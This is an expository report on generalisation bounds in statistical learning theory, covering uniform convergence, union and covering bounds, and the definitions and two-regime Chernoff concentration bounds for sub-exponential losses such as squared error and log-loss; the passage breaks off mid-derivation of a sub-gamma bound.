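# Sub-exponential losses and the limits of uniform generalisation bounds

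## What does a generalisation bound compare, and why must it hold for many models at once?

A generalisation bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory that limits the gap between a model's average error on the examples that produced it and its expected error on new ones. Most such bounds combine a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average of independent random quantities strays from its expected value, with some count of the models under consideration. This works well when the loss, the number that scores each prediction, has a fixed upper limit. Sub-exponential losses can have no upper limit, though their large values are about as rare as under an exponential distribution. For these losses, the usual square-root error rate holds only up to a certain size of gap, and a large enough collection of models pushes the gap past that size.

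### Loss, risk and empirical risk

In linear regression, each example pairs a list x of d measured inputs with a number y to predict. A model is a list w of d weights. Its prediction is the weighted sum w·x, and its loss on one example is the squared error (y − w·x)². So that we can compute everything, we assume that the inputs are independent standard normal variables and that y = w₀·x + noise, where the noise is also standard normal. The modeller doesn't know the weights w₀, which are fixed and have Euclidean norm at most 1.

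The risk R(w) is the expected loss of a fixed model on a fresh example. In this example it has a closed form:

R(w) = 1 + ‖w − w₀‖²

The noise contributes the 1, which no choice of weights can remove, and wrong weights add their squared distance from the right ones.

The modeller cannot compute R(w) without knowing the distribution, but has a sample of n examples. The theory assumes that these are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every example comes from the same distribution and none carries information about another. Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, concedes that this assumption sometimes fails, but nearly all analyses make it. The average loss over the sample is the empirical risk, R_n(w). Choosing the model with the smallest empirical risk is called empirical risk minimisation, and with the squared loss it is ordinary least squares.

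A bound needs two more numbers. The deviation t is the size of the gap between R_n and R whose probability we want to bound. The confidence level δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, so δ = 0.05 allows it to fail on at most one sample in twenty.

### A model chosen by looking at the data

If the weights are fixed before any data arrive, the n losses are independent, each with expected value R(w), and their average approaches R(w) as n grows. At w = w₀ the loss is the square of a standard normal variable and has variance 2, so with n = 100 the empirical risk has a standard deviation of √(2/100) ≈ 0.14 around the true risk of 1.

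When the weights are instead fitted by least squares to n = 100 examples with d = 50 inputs, the expected empirical risk is 1 − d/n = 0.5 and the expected risk is 1 + d/(n − d − 1) ≈ 2.02. A model fixed in advance with a risk of 2.02 would typically have an empirical risk within about 0.3 of that, but the fitted model's is about 1.5 lower. With d = 100, the fit passes through every point and the empirical risk is zero, however noisy the data. Sutherland gives a more extreme example, fitting polynomials of rising degree to a few points scattered around a cubic curve. The degree-3 fit has a training error of 0.23 and a test error of 0.34, while the degree-14 fit has a training error that rounds to 0.00 and a test error of 778,473.

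*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) shows why a bound proved for a fixed model need not hold for the trained one. For each model w, some samples are bad, meaning that R_n(w) lies far from R(w). A concentration inequality guarantees that the bad samples for w have total probability at most δ, but it doesn't identify them, and they can differ between models. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out the worst case, in which every sample is bad for the model that training selects from it. As a rough illustration, if each of 100 models had an independent 5% chance of having an empirical risk far below its true risk, this would happen to at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%, and minimising the empirical risk would tend to select such a model. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) adds that the trained model's losses are no longer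 independent, because the model depends on all the examples.

One way to avoid bounding many models at once is to set aside a second sample that is not used in training. The trained model does not depend on that sample, so the simple bound for a single fixed model applies. Nagarajan accepts that such a bound is about as tight as any can be, but objects that it does not explain why a model fitted to the first sample should do well on the second. Setting aside a second sample also leaves fewer examples for training.

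The usual remedy keeps one sample and asks for more. Compare the two statements:

- Fixed model: for every w, the probability that R(w) − R_n(w) ≤ t is at least 1 − δ.
- Uniform convergence: the probability that R(w) − R_n(w) ≤ t for every w is at least 1 − δ.

In the uniform statement, "for every w" is inside the probability. A single set of samples, with probability at most δ, contains every sample on which at least one model in the class has a large gap. Outside that set, the gap is small for every model, including the one that training returns, whatever the training method.

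It follows that empirical risk minimisation works. Let ŵ be the minimiser and v any competitor in the class. Then

R(ŵ) − R(v) = [R(ŵ) − R_n(ŵ)] + [R_n(ŵ) − R_n(v)] + [R_n(v) − R(v)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, because ŵ minimises R_n. If the gap is at most t in both directions, each outer bracket is at most t, so the risk of ŵ exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most 2t. The converse need not hold. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that uniform convergence gives only an upper bound on how badly a method generalises, and that requiring a small gap everywhere can be wasteful, since the class may contain poorly behaved models that training never selects.

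### Hoeffding's inequality

For a loss that always lies between 0 and some limit M, the standard concentration inequality is the one Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. For a fixed model and every t ≥ 0,

P( R(w) − R_n(w) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²/M²)

and the same holds for R_n(w) − R(w). This is the "probability of deviation t" form. To turn it into "deviation at confidence δ", set the right-hand side equal to δ, take logarithms to get 2nt²/M² = log(1/δ), and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

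R(w) ≤ R_n(w) + M √( log(1/δ) / 2n )

For a bound on the gap in both directions, replace 1/δ by 2/δ. (All logarithms are natural.)

The squared loss has no upper limit, so to apply this to the regression example we cap the loss at 4, replacing (y − w·x)² with 4 whenever it is larger. The cap lowers the risk of w₀ from 1 to about 0.92. With M = 4, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the permitted deviation is 4 × √(3.00/2,000) ≈ 0.155.

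Halving t takes four times the data, because n enters under a square root. Making δ smaller takes little extra data, because only its logarithm enters. This logarithmic dependence matters most once there are many models, and not every inequality provides it. Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only a finite variance, gives a deviation proportional to 1/√δ. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia compare this factor with the one for a normal variable, √(2 log(1/δ)). The factors are 3.2 and 2.1 at δ = 0.1, and 316.2 and 4.8 at δ = 0.00001.

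### The union bound

Suppose the class holds N models, all written down before the data arrive. The union bound is the fact that the probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Give each model a failure probability of δ/N. The N probabilities sum to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, for all N models at once,

R(w) ≤ R_n(w) + M √( (log N + log(1/δ)) / 2n )

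The bound depends on the number of models, N, only through log N. Kakade adds in *Concentration and ERM* that δ can be divided unequally among the models, as long as the division is fixed in advance. Models with larger shares of δ get tighter bounds.

In the capped regression example, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the permitted deviation grows like this:

| Number of models N | Confidence level for each model | Permitted deviation |
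|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.28 |
| 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.37 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰² | 1.37 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰² | 4.29 |

Covering a million models instead of one little more than doubles the permitted deviation. With 10¹⁰⁰ models, the deviation is larger than 0.92, the risk of the best possible model. With 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it exceeds the cap on the loss, so the inequality would hold for any model on any data. A bound that is true but too weak to be informative is called vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of a bound that guarantees only that a classifier's error rate is at most some number above 100%. For a loss in [0, M], the bound here becomes completely vacuous once log N + log(1/δ) reaches 2n, that is, once the number of models N grows about as fast as e²ⁿ.

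Large models are well past that point. Sutherland counts every setting of the bits in a 100-megabyte network as a separate model, which gives 2 to the power 800 million models and a log N of about 554 million. By this argument, it takes about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with a probability of only one half, that the trained network's error rate is within 20 percentage points of the best in the class.

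The union bound is looser than it needs to be because it treats every model as a separate chance of failure. Two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one weight have nearly the same loss on every example, so if one has a small generalisation gap, the other does too.

### Covers of a continuous class

The same observation deals with a class that is infinite. Let the candidates be all weight vectors w of length at most 1, the unit ball in d dimensions. A cover at radius ε is a finite set of vectors in the ball such that every w lies within distance ε of one of them, and the covering number N is the smallest size such a set can have. For the unit ball,

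(1/ε)^d ≤ N ≤ (1 + 2/ε)^d

The upper count comes from comparing volumes, as in Sutherland's *Infinite H with Covering Numbers* (2025). Suppose we pick points in the unit ball, each more than ε from all the others, until no more fit. These points form a cover, since any vector in the ball farther than ε from all of them could have been added. The balls of radius ε/2 around them do not overlap, and they all sit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Volume in d dimensions scales as the d-th power of the radius, so there are at most ((1 + ε/2)/(ε/2))^d = (1 + 2/ε)^d points. The lower count holds because the balls of radius ε around a cover must together have at least the volume of the unit ball. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the smallest cover has between 10¹⁰ and 1.7 × 10¹³ members. The error depends on the logarithm of this number, which is between 23 and 30. Both counts hold for any way of measuring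 length, provided the ball and the distances use the same one (Carnegie Mellon University notes, 2016).

Moving from the cover to the whole ball requires that nearby weights give nearby losses. Suppose that moving w by a distance ε changes both R and R_n by at most Lε. Then the gap at any w is at most the gap at the nearest member of the cover plus 2Lε, and the union bound over the cover gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every w in the ball,

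R(w) ≤ R_n(w) + M √( (d log(1 + 2/ε) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ) + 2Lε

A finer cover shrinks the last term and raises the count, but the higher count increases the bound only through log(1/ε), so a small radius adds little. In the capped example with d = 10, the loss changes by at most 4‖x‖ per unit of movement in w, and the inputs have an average length of about 3.1, so L is about 12.3. At n = 1,000, the best radius is near 0.002 and the permitted deviation is about 0.81, which is hardly useful when the risk is 0.92. At n = 100,000, with a radius of 0.0002, the deviation falls to 0.09. Sutherland does the same for logistic regression and lets ε shrink like 1/√n, which gives an error of order √(d log n / n).

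For a continuous class, the log N term therefore becomes roughly d log n, which is again far too large for a network with millions of weights. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes covering bounds over a fixed parameter space as textbook results that are vacuous for deep networks. It credits Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter with a 2019 proof that any uniform bound over a fixed class must be vacuous in deep learning. Nagarajan claims only that such bounds fail in some example settings with more parameters than data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* narrows the claim further, attributing the failures to cases where the empirical risk is far above the risk. It states that no such negative result is possible for bounds that only guard against an empirical risk that is too low.

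### A bound with no threshold

Hoeffding's inequality holds at every t ≥ 0, with no condition linking t to n or to M. This is because, for any random variable X confined to an interval of length M, the expected value of exp(λ(X − EX)) is at most exp(λ²M²/8) for every real number λ. The proof uses λ = 4t/M², which is therefore allowed for every t. The union bound can reduce the failure probability allowed for each model to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the formula for the deviation remains correct, although the deviation may be too large to be useful, as the table shows.

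The argument so far depends on M, the largest value of the loss, which was finite in the regression example only because the loss was capped. Without the cap, no finite M exists, and as M grows without limit the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality tends to 1 for every t. Unbounded losses are common in practice, and *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) calls the unbounded case the more general and more realistic one. Yet the average squared error of a fixed model still settles near its risk, with a standard deviation of 0.14 at n = 100 in the example above, so some inequality must describe this behaviour. What form does that inequality take, and for which deviations t does it hold?

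## Which losses are sub-exponential, and what do the variance and scale parameters measure?

The bound on E exp(λX) behind Hoeffding's inequality, where X is the loss minus its risk, may have no counterpart when the loss is unbounded. This expectation, as a function of λ, is the moment generating function (MGF) of X. Take a loss with the exponential distribution of mean 1, which exceeds s with probability exp(−s). Its risk is 1, and

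E exp(λ(loss − 1)) = exp(−λ)/(1 − λ) for λ < 1

At λ = 1 the expectation is infinite, because exp(λ · loss) grows as fast as the probability of large losses shrinks. A Hoeffding-type bound therefore cannot hold for all λ, but one does hold near zero. The logarithm of the right-hand side is λ²/2 + λ³/3 + λ⁴/4 + …, which is at most λ²/(2(1 − |λ|)), and so at most λ² when |λ| ≤ 1/2.

The general definition has the same shape. A centred variable X, meaning one with mean zero, is sub-exponential with parameters (ν, b) if

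E exp(λX) ≤ exp(λ²ν²/2) for every |λ| ≤ 1/b

The centred exponential loss has ν² = 2 and b = 2. If the inequality holds for every λ, X is sub-Gaussian, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, treat as the case b = 0. Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies both ν and b by that constant. X is sub-exponential for some pair (ν, b) exactly when its MGF is finite on some interval around zero, which Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference*, call Cramér's condition.

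### Tails, norms and moments

Authors do not agree on which definition to start from, as *Sub-Gaussian and subexponential fluctuation-response inequalities* (2020) remarks. Besides the MGF condition, three others are common:

- Tail decay: P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t/K) for every t ≥ 0.
- The ψ₁ norm ("psi-one"): the smallest K for which E exp(|X|/K) ≤ 2. X is sub-exponential if this number is finite.
- Bernstein's moment condition: E|X|ᵏ ≤ ½ k! v cᵏ⁻² for every whole number k ≥ 2, with fixed v and c.

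If a centred variable satisfies any one of these conditions for some constants, it satisfies all of them. The constants change with each conversion, though, so a bound converted two or three times can be many times looser than necessary.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable exceeds a with probability at most its mean divided by a. If X has norm K, applying this to exp(|X|/K) gives the tail bound with the same K. In the other direction, integrating the tail bound shows that E exp(|X|/s) is at most 1 + 2K/(s − K), which equals 2 at s = 3K, so the norm is at most three times the K in the tail bound.

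A bound on the norm gives a bound on the MGF through the power series of the exponential. Since E exp(|X|/K) ≤ 2, the terms E|X|ᵏ/(Kᵏ k!) for k ≥ 1 add up to at most 1. The series for the MGF has λ in place of 1/K and X in place of |X|, and its first-order term is zero because X has mean zero. For |λ| ≤ 1/K, each term with k ≥ 2 is at most λ²K² times the corresponding term of the first series. Hence E exp(λX) ≤ 1 + λ²K² ≤ exp(λ²K²), so X satisfies the definition with ν² = 2K² and b = K.

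Zhang and Chen derive the same step from the tail bound and get exp(4K²λ²) for |λ| < 1/(2K), so ν² = 8K² and b = 2K. They then state the result as ν = b = 2K, which does not follow from that bound but is true by the series argument. For the centred exponential loss, the variance is 1 and the norm K is about 1.53. The series route gives ν² ≈ 4.7 and b ≈ 1.53, the tail route gives ν² ≈ 18.7 and b ≈ 3.06, and the direct calculation gave ν² = 2 and b = 2.

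If X has parameters (ν, b), its norm is at most 1.73 times the larger of ν and b. This follows from bounding exp(|X|/s) by exp(X/s) + exp(−X/s).

Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, use the same symbol for a different norm, the largest value of (E|X|ᵖ)^(1/p)/p over p. The two norms agree up to a constant factor, but the uncentred exponential loss has norm 1 under their definition and 2 under the other. They also show that subtracting the mean at most doubles the norm, so in principle one can work with the raw loss and correct for centring afterwards.

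Bernstein's moment condition keeps more information, because it has two constants. Setting k = 2 shows that v is at least the variance, and c controls how fast the higher moments grow. Putting the condition into the series for the MGF gives

log E exp(λX) ≤ λ²v / (2(1 − c|λ|)) for |λ| < 1/c

A variable with this property is called sub-gamma with variance factor v and scale c, after the gamma distribution, which satisfies it for positive λ. The exponential loss above satisfies it with v = 1 and c = 1, so v is its true variance. Restricting to |λ| ≤ 1/(2c) bounds the denominator below by a constant and gives ν² = 2v and b = 2c. Conversely, any (ν, b) sub-exponential variable is sub-gamma with v = ν² and c = b. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) defines sub-gamma variables alongside the norms and uses them to get sharp guarantees. It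 also states that when independent variables are summed, their variance factors add and the scale is the largest of the individual scales.

### Squared errors, products and bounded losses

The regression example of the previous section, without its cap, has a sub-exponential loss. For a fixed w the residual y − w·x is normal with variance R(w), so the loss is R(w)Z², where Z is a standard normal variable. The square Z² has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and

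E exp(λ(Z² − 1)) = exp(−λ)/√(1 − 2λ) ≤ exp(2λ²) for |λ| ≤ 1/4

so that (ν, b) = (2, 4), the pair given by both Bandeira and colleagues and Zhang and Chen. Scaling gives ν = 2R(w) and b = 4R(w). At the true weights w₀, where only the noise remains, these are 2 and 4 in units of the noise variance. At the far side of the unit ball, where w can be a distance 2 from w₀ and the risk is 5, they are 10 and 20. One loss function therefore has different parameters for different models, and a bound that covers a whole class has to use the worst of them.

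Squared error is sub-exponential whenever the residual is sub-Gaussian, even if the residual is not normal. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) states the underlying result, that a variable is sub-Gaussian if and only if its square is sub-exponential. The general constants are much worse, however. For a residual with sub-Gaussian parameter σ² = 1, Zhang and Chen obtain ν = 8√2 and b = 8 for the centred square, so ν² is 128, compared with 4 in the normal case.

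Products behave in the same way as squares. If X and Y are sub-Gaussian, with K and L the smallest numbers for which E exp(X²/K²) ≤ 2 and E exp(Y²/L²) ≤ 2, then XY has ψ₁ norm at most KL. The proof uses |XY|/(KL) ≤ ½(X²/K² + Y²/L²) and the convexity of the exponential, and it does not need X and Y to be independent. Products appear as soon as one compares two regression models, because the difference between their losses factorises:

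(y − w·x)² − (y − v·x)² = ((v − w)·x)(2y − (w + v)·x)

In the example, both factors are normal and usually dependent. For two independent standard normals, the MGF of the product is exactly 1/√(1 − λ²), which gives ν² ≈ 1.39 with b ≈ 1.41. The norm argument gives ν² ≈ 14.2 with b ≈ 2.67 for the same product.

A loss bounded between 0 and M is also sub-exponential, and Hoeffding's calculation gives ν² = M²/4 with b = 0. For the regression loss capped at 4, ν² = 4, the same as for the uncapped loss at w₀. When the loss rarely comes near M, its variance σ² can be far below M²/4. Zhang and Chen's version of Bernstein's inequality for bounded variables then gives a sub-gamma condition with v = σ² and c = M/3, which implies ν² = 2σ² and b = 2M/3. For a classifier that makes errors on 1% of examples, with a loss of 1 for each error, ν² falls from 0.25 to 0.02 while b rises from 0 to 0.67. A loss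 can therefore have more than one valid pair (ν², b), and which pair gives the tighter bound depends on the size of the deviation.

### Log-loss

A probability model assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and its log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. This loss has no upper limit, since the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that there are K outcomes (from here on K is a count) and that the model is correct, so outcome k occurs with exactly the probability pₖ that the model assigns. Then

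E exp(loss) = Σ pₖ · (1/pₖ) = K

and by Markov's inequality the loss exceeds s with probability at most K exp(−s). Large losses come only from outcomes that the model considers rare, and if the model is correct those outcomes are rare.

Zhao (2020), in *An Optimal Uniform Concentration Inequality for Discrete Entropies on Finite Alphabets*, points out that standard inequalities treat the logarithms as arbitrary coefficients, so their bounds become useless as some pₖ approaches zero, even though the chance of incurring the loss −log pₖ also vanishes. Zhao's bound holds for every choice of probabilities at once. In this report's notation, a correct model's log-loss over K outcomes has ν² = 2(log K)² and b = log K when K is at least 17. With 50,000 outcomes, ν² is about 234 and b is about 10.8.

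The order (log K)² cannot be improved. If one outcome has probability ½ and the others share the remaining ½ equally, the standard deviation of the loss is ½ log(K − 1), or 5.4 for 50,000 outcomes.

With infinitely many outcomes, E exp(λ · loss) is the sum of pₖ^(1−λ), which may diverge for every λ > 0. *An Effective Bernstein-type Bound on Shannon Entropy over Countably Infinite Alphabets* (2021) finds that its condition for exponential concentration holds when the probabilities decay like a power law or faster, and fails when the tail is heavier than any power law. For example, if pₖ is proportional to 1/(k (log k)³), a correct model has finite risk but its log-loss isn't sub-exponential.

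The first step of the argument fails for a wrong model. If outcomes occur with probabilities pₖ and the model assigns qₖ, then E exp(loss) is Σ pₖ/qₖ, which can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose that k has the geometric distribution, with probability 2⁻ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and that qₖ is proportional to exp(−k²). The loss is then k² plus a constant. Its mean is finite (6 plus that constant), but the probability that it exceeds a large s is about 2^(−√s). This decays more slowly than any exponential in s, so the MGF is infinite for every λ > 0.

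If there are finitely many outcomes and a wrong model gives none of them zero probability, its log-loss is bounded and therefore sub-exponential. But the parameters depend on the smallest probability qₖ that the model assigns. A model that gives probability exp(−1000) to an outcome that happens half the time has a loss of 1,000 on half the examples. If a class contains such models, no useful pair (ν, b) holds for all of them.

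Zhao extends his bound to some wrong models, using grouped data where the model gives every member of a group the group's average probabilities. The model is wrong for individual members, but across the group each outcome still occurs as often as the model predicts.

One can also change the model. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) notes that cross-entropy, the log-loss used to train neural networks, becomes bounded if the predicted probability always stays above some positive constant. Mixing 1% of the uniform distribution into the predictions ensures this. With 50,000 outcomes, the loss then never exceeds about 15.4, and the mixing adds at most about 0.01 to the loss on any example.

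### Losses that fail the definition

In the literature on heavy tails, a "subexponential" distribution has a tail that decays more slowly than any exponential, which is nearly the opposite of the meaning here. The prefix refers to the rate of decay in that literature and to the size of the tail in this report. The hyphen doesn't reliably distinguish the two meanings, since *Sub-Gaussian and subexponential fluctuation-response inequalities* uses the unhyphenated word for light tails.

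The log-normal distribution is subexponential in the heavy-tail sense but not in the sense used in this report. If Z is standard normal, the loss exp(Z) has mean about 1.65 and variance about 4.67, so its sample average converges to its mean. But exp(λ exp(Z)) has infinite expectation for every λ > 0, because λ exp(z) eventually outgrows the z²/2 in the normal density's exponent. The moments also grow too fast. For a sub-exponential variable, (E|X|ᵏ)^(1/k) grows at most in proportion to k, whereas for this loss it is exp(k/2), which is 148 at k = 10 and 22,026 at k = 20. The log-normal loss exceeds 100 about twice in a million examples, while an exponential loss with the same mean does so with probability about 5 × 10⁻²⁷.

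Between the two lies the sub-Weibull family, which Kuchibhotla and Chakrabortty (2018), in *Moving Beyond Sub-Gaussianity in High Dimensional Statistics*, develop. A variable is sub-Weibull of order α if its tail satisfies

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/K)^α)

for some K > 0. Order 2 is sub-Gaussian, order 1 is sub-exponential, and bounded variables count as order infinity. Smaller orders mean heavier tails, and below order 1 the MGF may be infinite for every λ > 0.

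Squaring a variable halves its order. Squared error is therefore sub-exponential when the noise is sub-Gaussian, but it is of order ½ when the noise has only exponential tails. Kuchibhotla and Chakrabortty's example of estimating the variance of a regression slope also involves heavier tails. The estimate averages terms of the form X²(Y − Xβ)², which are products of four factors and may have no finite MGF around zero even when X and Y are sub-Gaussian. The log-normal has no order, because the kth root of its kth moment grows faster than any power of k.

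### What each parameter responds to

The variance parameter reflects how the MGF behaves near λ = 0. For small λ, the left side of the definition is about 1 + λ²Var(X)/2 and the right side is about 1 + λ²ν²/2, so ν² cannot be smaller than the variance. The scale parameter sets the range of λ around zero on which the bound must hold. If the loss has a tail like exp(−t/m), the MGF is infinite at λ = 1/m, so b must be larger than m however small the variance is.

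A loss that is usually zero and occasionally large shows the difference between the variance and scale parameters. Let the loss be 0 with probability 1 − p, and otherwise exponential with mean m. The logarithm of its centred MGF is at most pm²λ²/(1 − m|λ|), which gives ν² = 4pm² and b = 2m. With p = 0.01 and m = 10, the risk is 0.1, the variance is 1.99, ν² = 4 and b = 20. The table compares this loss with three others that have a variance of 2.

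| Loss | ν² | b | Probability of a loss at least 20 above the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2.83, equally likely | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential with mean 1.41 | 4 | 2.83 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Square of a standard normal variable | 4 | 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0 with probability 0.99, otherwise exponential with mean 10 | 4 | 20 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |

The last three losses have the same ν², but their scales differ by a factor of seven. If the rare loss becomes rarer, with p = 0.0001, ν² drops to 0.04 while b stays at 20, so ν is a hundredth of b. We would learn little about b from more ordinary examples, since 99.99% of examples have a loss of exactly zero.

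The ψ₁ norm combines the two parameters into one number, which for such losses follows the scale. For the rare loss it is about 10, whether p is 0.01 or 0.0001. Converting it back gives ν² ≈ 200 in both cases, although the variances are 2 and 0.02. Maurer and Pontil prove more generally that if a centred variable between −1 and 1 exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most ε, its standard deviation is at most 2√ε. Their bound on its ψ₁ norm shrinks only like 1/log(1/ε).

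They fix this with an inequality that keeps the norm as the scale but replaces the variance parameter with a higher moment. With the fourth moment, the value for the rare loss is about 49 instead of 200 at p = 0.01, and about 4.9 at p = 0.0001. Lower moments come closer to the variance, but the scale term in the inequality grows without limit as the order of the moment falls towards two.

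## Why does the square-root bound stop holding beyond a threshold deviation?

The proof uses a larger λ for larger deviations. Hoeffding's inequality allows any λ, but for a sub-exponential loss λ can be at most 1/b, so the square-root bound stops holding once the deviation requires a larger λ.

### The Chernoff method

Let Xᵢ be the loss on example i minus the risk. The n examples are independent and each Xᵢ is sub-exponential with parameters (ν, b). The empirical risk exceeds the risk by at least t exactly when X₁ + … + Xₙ is at least nt, or equivalently, for any λ > 0, when exp(λ(X₁ + … + Xₙ)) is at least exp(λnt). Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this event:

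P( R_n − R ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−λnt) · E exp(λ(X₁ + … + Xₙ))

The exponential of a sum is a product, and for independent variables the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. Each of the n factors is at most exp(λ²ν²/2), as long as λ ≤ 1/b. Therefore

P( R_n − R ≥ t ) ≤ exp( n(−λt + λ²ν²/2) ) for every λ between 0 and 1/b

The left side does not involve λ, so we can pick the λ that makes the right side smallest. The expression −λt + λ²ν²/2 is a parabola in λ that starts at zero, falls to its minimum of −t²/(2ν²) at λ = t/ν², and then rises. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (de Lima, 2025) splits the proof according to where that minimum lies.

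If t ≤ ν²/b, the best λ is at most 1/b and we can use it. If t > ν²/b, the lowest point lies beyond 1/b, and the parabola is still falling when λ reaches the end of its range. The best available choice is then λ = 1/b, which gives −t/b + ν²/2b². Since ν²/b is less than t, this is at most −t/2b. The result is the two-regime bound:

- Gaussian regime, t ≤ ν²/b: P( R_n − R ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−nt²/2ν²)
- exponential regime, t > ν²/b: P( R_n − R ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−nt/2b)

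The two formulas give the same value at the threshold. The definition also covers negative λ, so the same bound holds for R − R_n, and bounding both directions at once multiplies the bound by 2.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) gives a shorter proof with a single parameter, setting ν = b and rescaling the loss so that both equal 1. The choice λ = min(1, t) then covers both regimes. Using one parameter loosens the bound only a little when ν and b are similar, but much more for the previous section's rare loss, which is zero 99% of the time and otherwise exponential with mean 10. That loss has ν² = 4 and b = 20. A single parameter would have to be larger than 10, so ν² would rise above 100. With n = 1,000 and t = 0.1, the bound on the failure probability would rise from 0.29 to more than 0.95.

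The method is named after Herman Chernoff, who published it in 1952 and credited it to Herman Rubin. Harald Cramér had published nearly the same idea in 1938. Sergei Bernstein's inequality dates from 1924, and *Basic Probability Inequalities for Sums of Independent Random Variables* describes it as one of the first exponential bounds for sums.

### One restriction in three forms

In the Gaussian regime, setting exp(−nt²/2ν²) equal to δ and solving for t gives the square-root bound

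t = ν √( 2 log(1/δ) / n )

and the λ behind it is t/ν². Since t, λ and δ determine one another, we can state the condition for the bound in terms of any of them:

- λ ≤ 1/b
- t ≤ ν²/b
- log(1/δ) ≤ nν²/(2b²)

An exponentially distributed loss with mean 1 has ν² = 2 and b = 2, so λ can be at most 1/2 and the threshold deviation is 1, as large as the risk itself. With n = 1,000, the square-root bound holds when log(1/δ) is at most 250, which allows δ as small as exp(−250), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Nobody needs that much confidence about one model, and δ gets this small only when a union bound divides it among an enormous number of models.

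The sample size appears only in the third condition. An average of n losses is itself sub-exponential, with parameters ν/√n and b/n, and n cancels in the ratio that sets the threshold. More data makes a deviation of 1 far less likely but doesn't bring a deviation of 1.5 into the Gaussian regime. The smallest admissible δ shrinks exponentially with n. For the exponential loss it is exp(−n/4), which is 0.08 at n = 10, 10⁻¹¹ at n = 100 and 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁶ at n = 10,000. The usual δ = 0.05 is admissible once n reaches 12.

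Zhang and Chen's Gaussian range widens with n because they multiply the average by √n, and in those units the threshold grows like √n. For the exponential loss, which has variance 1, a deviation of 1 is 10 standard deviations of the average at n = 100 and about 32 at n = 1,000. Zhang and Chen connect this widening to the central limit theorem, which describes the average on the scale of its standard deviation.

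The range of deviations below the threshold varies widely among the losses in the previous section. The last column gives the smallest δ for which the square-root bound holds when n = 1,000.

| Loss | ν² | b | Threshold ν²/b | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | exp(−250) |
| Square of a standard normal variable | 4 | 4 | 1 | exp(−125) |
| Log-loss of a correct model, 50,000 outcomes | 234 | 10.8 | 21.6 | exp(−1000) |
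| 0 with probability 0.99, otherwise exponential with mean 10 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 | exp(−5) ≈ 0.007 |
| 0 with probability 0.9999, otherwise exponential with mean 10 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.002 | exp(−0.05) ≈ 0.95 |

For the last loss, the square-root bound is useless at n = 1,000, even for a single model. Reaching δ = 0.05 takes about 60,000 examples.

In the regression example, ν = 2R(w) and b = 4R(w), so the threshold for a model w is its risk R(w). The smallest δ for which the square-root bound holds is exp(−n/8), whatever the weights.

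When the examples have different distributions, Zhang and Chen's version of the bound uses the average of the variance parameters but the largest of the scale parameters. Suppose that 999 losses are exponential with mean 1 and one is exponential with mean 50. The average ν² is about 7 and the largest b is 100, so that one loss lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.07.

The threshold also depends on the choice of (ν, b). For the exponential loss, b = 2 came from restricting |λ| to at most 1/2 for convenience. With ν² = 2, the defining inequality holds up to λ ≈ 0.684, so b can be as small as 1.46, which raises the threshold from 1 to 1.37. Markov's inequality gives only upper bounds, so the proof does not show whether the true tail changes near either threshold.

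In some applications one can always make the sample large enough to stay below the threshold. de Lima applies the two-regime bound for squares of normal variables to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which concerns compressing high-dimensional points into m dimensions by a random linear map. The squared distance between two points after the map, divided by its original value, is distributed as an average of m squared standard normal variables, so m plays the role of the sample size. To keep every squared distance within a factor of 1 ± ε with ε < 1, the proof needs only deviations below the threshold of 1. A union bound over all pairs gives the number of dimensions, which is about 3,400 for 1,000 points, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. With more points, one uses more dimensions. In learning, the sample is usually fixed before anyone decides how many models to compare, so comparing more models can push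 the deviation past the threshold.

### A formula for every deviation

The sub-gamma condition of the previous section leads to a bound with no case distinction:

log E exp(λX) ≤ λ²v / (2(1 − c|λ|)) for |λ| < 1/c

As λ approaches 1/c the right side grows without limit, so the best λ never sits at the edge of the range. Take λ = t/(v + ct), which is below 1/c for every t. Then 1 − cλ = v/(v + ct), and the right side of the condition simplifies to λt/2. The exponent is n(−λt + λt/2) = −nλt/2, so

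P( R_n − R ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −nt² / (2(v + ct)) )

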